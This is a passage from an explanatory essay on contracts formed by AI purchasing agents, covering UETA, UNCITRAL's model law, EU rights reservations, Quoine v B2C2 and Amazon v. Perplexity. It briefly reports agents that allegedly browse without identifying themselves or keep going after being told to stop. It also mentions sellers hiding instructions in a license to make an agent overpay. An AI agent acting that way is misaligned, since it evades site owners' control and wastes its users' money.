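Sales of single articles most resemble the simulations because prices are visible and agents buy often. But the official record may explain the council's vote for free, and a new seller can summarize it within minutes. An operator willing to scrape would pay only about 0.3 cents, based on the earlier figures, however closely the newspapers coordinate. Large licenses have fewer substitutes, but their terms are private and contracts are infrequent, so it is hard for sellers to notice and punish a rival's discount.

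Tacit collusion among many independent newspapers is therefore unlikely to keep prices high for long. A shared pricing service is a more serious risk, because newspapers that use one don't need to watch or punish rivals. The service couldn't make an assistant pay five cents for facts it can get free, but it could raise the price of reporting that only its customers publish.

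## Who is bound by what the agents agree

Suppose the newspaper sells the tram story for one cent on condition that the assistant uses it only to answer questions, and a year later someone trains a model on it. To win a claim for breach, the newspaper has to show that a contract existed, that it binds the company it is suing, and that the training took place. The relevant court rulings concern cryptocurrency trades, online shopping and scraping. None involves a page sold through a 402 response or negotiation between language models, so applying them to the tram story takes some guesswork.

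### Contracts that no person reviewed

The lack of a human reader is the easiest of the newspaper's problems to resolve. In the United States, section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has enacted, allows two "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed their actions or the resulting terms. The definition of an electronic agent covers any program that acts without a person's review, including both language models and ten-line scripts that pay one-cent charges. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court can't reject a contract solely because electronic agents formed it, as long as their actions are legally attributable to the person it would bind.

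These statutes remove an objection, but a contract still requires one side to make an offer and the other to accept it. Section 14 leaves its terms to ordinary contract law.

The *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which the United Nations commission on trade law adopted in July 2024 (UNCITRAL, 2025), takes a similar approach. It is a template and has no force until a country enacts it. Under its rules, a court can't reject a contract just because no person reviewed it, because its terms consist of computer code, or because they depend on data that keeps changing. The newspaper could therefore publish its terms only as an RSL file and let software reset the price every hour. A court could still reject those terms for other reasons, for example because they are too vague or unfair.

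The law already covers forming a contract through an AI agent. On that point, Anthropic went too far when it wrote in its report on Project Deal that legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet". One employee's agent in the project bought him the same snowboard he already owned, and under section 14 the lack of human review wouldn't get him out of such a purchase. The law is much less developed on how responsibility divides among the user, the operator and the company that made the model.

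### Paying, taking a license and merely fetching

Payment after a 402 response is the clearest case of agreement, because the agent accepts a stated price, though the two sides may have agreed on little else. Neither Pay Per Crawl's price header nor an x402 authorization includes a promise not to train on the article. A newspaper that wants this promise has to include it in terms the agent's operator accepts, such as in the 402 response or in a contract the operator signs when it opens an account.

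An RSL license token is better evidence that the operator accepted the ban on training, because the agent's application for the token includes the ban. The operator could hardly claim that it had no notice of it.

An agent that only fetches a page is much harder to bind. US courts generally ask whether the visitor had notice of the site's terms and did something that showed agreement. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to enforce terms that a customer could have read only by following a link at the bottom of the page. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), the Second Circuit in New York enforced terms against Verio, whose software queried Register.com's database every day. Register.com displayed the terms only after each query, but Verio admitted that it knew them and kept submitting queries.

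By that reasoning, an agent that reads the newspaper's `License:` line and then takes the story is easier to bind than one that never opens robots.txt, so operators benefit from not checking the file. A publisher can reduce that advantage by writing to the operator, since a letter also gives notice.

Even an operator that knows the terms may not have broken them. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (January 2024), a federal judge in California found that Facebook's and Instagram's terms didn't prohibit scraping public pages while logged out. Four months later, another judge on the same court dismissed X's contract claims against Bright Data over scraping, holding that copyright law overrode X's ban on copying posts that belonged to its users. This ruling applies less well to a newspaper, which owns most of its articles. The Second Circuit held in *Forest Park Pictures v. Universal Television Network*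 (2012) that copyright law doesn't override a promise to pay. The one-cent fee may therefore be easier to enforce as a contract than an instruction not to copy.

Robots.txt has fared worse in court as a form of access control. The publisher Ziff Davis argued that by ignoring the file, OpenAI had violated the US ban on circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed that claim because robots.txt is only a request to stay away and doesn't block crawlers. A publisher whose server withholds the story until it receives a payment or a valid token has a stronger case, because a crawler with neither has to defeat that check to get the story.

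### Reserving rights in Europe

In the European Union, a site can restrict training without the crawler's agreement. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rightholder has expressly reserved that use in an appropriate way, such as by machine-readable means for online content. If the newspaper has made a valid reservation, a company that copies the tram story for commercial training can't rely on this exception and may infringe copyright. Research organizations have a separate exception that applies even when rights are reserved. The EU's AI Act also requires companies that provide general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting reservations.

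Courts have disagreed about what counts as a machine-readable reservation of rights. In *DPG Media v. HowardsHome* (2024), an Amsterdam court found that publishers hadn't reserved their rights against a news-monitoring company, because their robots.txt files named certain AI crawlers but not that company's. In Hamburg, a photographer sued LAION, a nonprofit that had copied one of his pictures for a training dataset. The trial court suggested in 2024 that a reservation in ordinary language might be enough if software could understand it. The appeals court was stricter in December 2025, finding no proof that the technology available when LAION made the copy in 2021 could have acted on such a reservation. LAION won both times under exceptions to copyright.

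Language models can now read plain English well, so a sentence in a site's legal terms has a better chance of counting as a reservation of rights than it had in 2021. A general rule in a standard format is still safer. Cloudflare's Content Signals provide one, and the accompanying text states that any restriction is an express reservation under article 4 of the directive. But the directive requires the rightholder to make the reservation, so an AI company could argue that a default set by Cloudflare doesn't count. A court might well answer that the owner adopted the default by letting Cloudflare manage the robots.txt file.

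A reservation can make unlicensed training unlawful, but it can't create a debt. It also may not apply to an assistant that fetches a single article to answer a question, because lawyers dispute whether this counts as text and data mining.

### A bargain at 250 times the market price

An agent may also accept a price that no sensible person would. The leading case on such bargains is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), which concerned programs trading at posted prices. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and supplied it with orders through its own program, which took prices from other exchanges. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update the program, which then lost access to its price data.

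B2C2, a trading firm, used a program that set its prices from the orders already on Quoine's exchange. Its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether in case there were too few orders. On April 19, the exchange's software closed out the positions of two customers who had borrowed ether, buying at the best price available. B2C2 sold about 309 ether in 13 trades for 3,092 bitcoin, compared with about 12 bitcoin at the market rate of about 0.04. Quoine canceled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

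B2C2 won on breach of contract. The majority, four judges according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020), held that the programs had formed valid contracts even though nobody knew the trades would happen. Quoine argued that the customers had made a mistake that canceled the contracts. The majority answered that the customers were wrong about the circumstances in which the trades would take place, but not about the terms.

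Both programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so the majority also assessed B2C2's knowledge by looking at what its programmer, Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the code until the trades. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept 10 bitcoin, and whether he was trying to profit from such a mistake. They found that he wasn't. He had added the fallback price so that the program could keep running when the exchange had too few orders. The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have allowed the trades to be undone, because any reasonable trader who learned of them would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

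Suppose the newspaper's server quotes $2.50 for the tram story, 250 times the usual price, and an agent without a ceiling pays. Under the majority's approach, the operator is probably bound by the deal, since its agent received the correct price and accepted it. The operator would have a better case if the newspaper had programmed its server to quote $2.50 only to agents that accept any price, because the code would then be evidence of a plan to exploit them.

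A seller that posts the wrong price by accident is in a stronger position, because its mistake concerns a term of the contract. In the *Digilandmall* case, Singapore's courts held that an online shop did not have to sell printers worth S$3,854 for S$66 to buyers who knew the price was an error. An operator that programmed its crawler to search for misplaced decimal points could be unable to enforce the resulting contracts for the same reason.

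The majority's method works less well for language models. A deterministic program applies preset rules, as *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* explains, but a language model may respond differently to the same prompt. The programmer's knowledge therefore does little to explain why the agent accepted a price. A court could still look at the agent's instructions and at what its operator learned before the purchase. The Singapore majority treated knowledge gained after programming as relevant, so an operator that notices sellers' pricing errors in its logs and lets the agent keep buying would be taking a risk.

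UNCITRAL offers countries an optional rule for such cases. One side can't rely on an automated action that the other could not reasonably have expected if it knew, or should have known, that the other did not expect it. This rule would help a buyer whose agent pays $2.50 because the seller hid instructions in its license. It wouldn't help the buyer of the second snowboard unless the seller had reason to know that he already owned one. UNCITRAL made the rule optional because its members thought existing law could handle unexpected results and a special rule might interfere with it.

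In the United States, section 10 of UETA lets an individual undo some errors made while dealing with another party's program. It gives no similar right when two programs deal with each other, so an operator would have to rely on the general law of mistake.

### Following one breach

If someone trains a model on the tram story despite a license that covers only answers, the operator is the obvious company to sue. Under the Model Law, an automated action is attributed to whoever uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. UNCITRAL's guide lists considerations such as who deployed the system, who controlled how it operated and who benefited. All three point to an assistant company that runs the agent on its own servers and holds the license account. The parties can agree on a different rule, including through a platform they both use, so Cloudflare's terms could set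 the rule for Pay Per Crawl. Liability for the action is a separate question that depends on the contract and other law.

A claim against the reader would be weak, because the reader asked one question and had no say in the training. The claim would be stronger if the reader had used an agent through their own newspaper subscription, because the subscription terms bind the reader directly. If that agent saved articles for training, the newspaper could cancel the subscription even if the reader didn't know.

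The model developer is often the same company as the operator. A separate developer that received the text from the operator has promised the newspaper nothing. The newspaper would probably need a copyright claim against it, and in the US the developer would argue fair use, the rule that permits some copying without permission. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), a federal judge held that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated ones wasn't. If courts applied the same reasoning to licensed news, the newspaper might be left with only its contract claim against the operator. The operator could then try to recover its loss from the developer, and the Model Law doesn't affect such claims.

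The facilitator that transferred the cent has little connection to the breach. It needed to know the amount and the wallets, and it made no promise about how anyone would use the article. Cloudflare is more involved in the deal because it is the merchant of record in Pay Per Crawl, but it probably isn't responsible for what a buyer does with the article a year later unless it promised the newspaper to enforce the license.

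The newspaper may also have made mistakes. If the story included a freelancer's photograph that the newspaper had no right to license, the operator paid for permission the newspaper couldn't give. If robots.txt allowed training while the RSL file prohibited it, the operator will cite robots.txt.

### Whether a user's permission is enough

A reader's permission matters most when a site refuses agents altogether, which is the issue in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon sued in November 2025. It accused Perplexity of failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone and of refusing to stop when asked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

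An earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), favored Amazon. The Ninth Circuit held that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords, and that continuing to access the platform after a cease-and-desist letter violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, finding that the user's permission could not replace Amazon's (Cooley, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit paused the injunction about a week later.

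On August 4 the Ninth Circuit lifted the restrictions on Perplexity's assistant accessing Amazon. According to the opinion, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating Amazon's site. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the judges reasoned that the assistant is a tool, so it is the user who "accesses" Amazon's computers. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges.

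For now, a user's permission is probably enough under the federal hacking law when the agent works through the user's own computer. But the court wrote that it did "not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and left open other claims against Perplexity. In a footnote, it added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. The ruling also doesn't require Amazon to serve the agent, so Amazon can still try to block it.

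In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman points to a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy up seats. By his account, Ticketmaster prevailed on several legal theories even though the brokers operated the software themselves. Perplexity could lose in a similar way. Goldman also worries that if courts rely on site terms, people could face legal claims for not checking for permission before visiting a site. But Amazon had made its refusal unmistakable, and he sees no easy way to reconcile the two concerns.

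Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on September 10 the court left it in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The accusation could matter because the August ruling applies only to the facts then before the court.

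Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Users saw a message that an unauthorized agent violated conditions they had agreed to. Amazon complained, among other things, that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing. About three weeks later, Meta began signing some of Muse's requests, though there is no evidence that it did so because of Amazon's complaint.

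The newspaper's options depend largely on where the agent runs. If a subscriber's agent reads the tram story through the subscriber's own browser, the August ruling makes a hacking claim against the agent's maker difficult. The newspaper would have to rely on its subscription terms or block the agent. If the agent runs on its operator's servers, those servers contact the newspaper directly, and the ruling gives the operator much less protection.

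### What the records prove

To prove a breach, the newspaper first has to show what the operator agreed to. The signed receipts in Chowdhury's terms.txt provide evidence of this. Each receipt contains the delivery details, an identifier for the version of the terms, and a hash of the operator's request signature. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and it changes if the data changes.

The server adds each receipt to a log in which every entry depends on the one before it. If *r*ₙ is the latest receipt and H is the hash function, the log's new fingerprint is

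*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ).

Removing receipt 500 from a log of 1,000 changes every fingerprint from there to the end, so an operator that saved the final fingerprint can detect the removal. But if only the newspaper has that fingerprint, it can rebuild the log without receipt 500 and nobody will notice. The newspaper should therefore regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone independent.

The receipts are incomplete as evidence. They contain the article's path but no hash of its text, so they don't show whether the server delivered the article or an error page. They identify the terms by a label such as "2026-09-01", so each side should save the terms file in case the other later disputes its contents. A receipt carries only the newspaper's signature, so the newspaper should also keep the operator's original signed request, which includes the declared purpose.

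Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed records, called mandates, to address a different dispute, over whether the user authorized a purchase. An intent mandate sets limits in advance, for example news articles at up to two cents each. A cart mandate covers particular goods at a particular price, and both the seller and the user sign it. The bank or card network receives a payment mandate, which records that an agent was involved and whether the user was present. For one-cent articles, an intent mandate is the practical choice because one signature covers many purchases.

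If an agent pays $2.50 under a two-cent mandate, the record shows that it exceeded its limit. A newspaper that received the mandate before the sale knew about the limit and would have trouble insisting on the money. But the user, who signed the mandate, made no promise about what the operator would do with the article afterward.

| Record | Who signs it | What it helps prove | What it leaves open |
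|---|---|---|---|
| Signed request | Operator | Who asked for the story and for what declared purpose | Whether the declaration was true |
| License token | License server, if it signs its tokens | That the server issued a license | Whether the operator obeyed it |
| Signed receipt | Newspaper | That the server recorded a delivery under certain terms | Which text it delivered |
| Log fingerprint held by an outsider | Nobody has to | That nobody has since changed earlier receipts | Whether the receipts were accurate |
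| Intent mandate | User | That the user authorized purchases within limits | Whether the purchase was sensible |
| x402 transfer | Agent's wallet | That a cent reached the newspaper | What the cent paid for |

None of these records can show that someone trained on the story, because they cover only events up to delivery. Adding more signatures to the exchange wouldn't change that. The operator could promise to keep a signed log of its training data, but it could still leave the tram story out.

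Evidence of training has to come from elsewhere. The model may reproduce distinctive passages, as *The New York Times* alleged in its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI, or a court may order the AI company to disclose its training data. A newspaper could also give each operator a slightly different wording. If a model later repeated one operator's version, the text probably came through that operator, although someone could have copied it from an answer by that operator's assistant. This is unlikely to work for a single local story, because models rarely memorize a text that appears only once in their training data.

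### Refunds, lost standing and damages

A refund mainly protects the buyer. It helps an agent that paid for an empty page, or an operator that wants its $2.50 back after a pricing error. It doesn't help the newspaper after unauthorized training on its content, since returning the cent would leave the newspaper worse off.

Losing verified status can hurt a dishonest operator more than a small lawsuit. Chowdhury proposes revoking that status when an operator's behavior contradicts its declared purpose, and Cloudflare can do this without a trial. In the earlier example, an operator's standing was worth $50,000, but revoking it pays the newspaper nothing.

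Contract damages would usually cover what the newspaper lost. If it would have sold training rights to the tram story for five cents, it might recover five cents. At that price, a breach involving 10,000 articles would be worth $500, which would pay for little of a lawyer's time. The license could set a higher sum in advance, but US courts enforce such clauses only if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the harm and not a penalty. A newspaper that sold the story to an anonymous x402 wallet may not even know whom to sue.

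Copyright damages can be much larger. US law allows $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, the minimum being 15,000 times the five-cent license fee, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. To claim these damages, the newspaper generally must have registered the work before the infringement began or within three months of publication, and a court may treat a whole edition as one work. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle the *Bartz* claims. That case concerned pirated copies, so it is only a rough guide to what an operator might pay for exceeding a license.

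The wording of the license can determine which kind of damages is available. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit distinguished between exceeding the limits of a license, which can infringe copyright, and breaking a separate promise, which may only breach the contract. The newspaper should therefore license the tram story for use in answers only, as RSL's `permits` element does. If it licenses the story for all uses and adds a promise by the licensee not to train on it, its damages for a breach may be limited to five cents.
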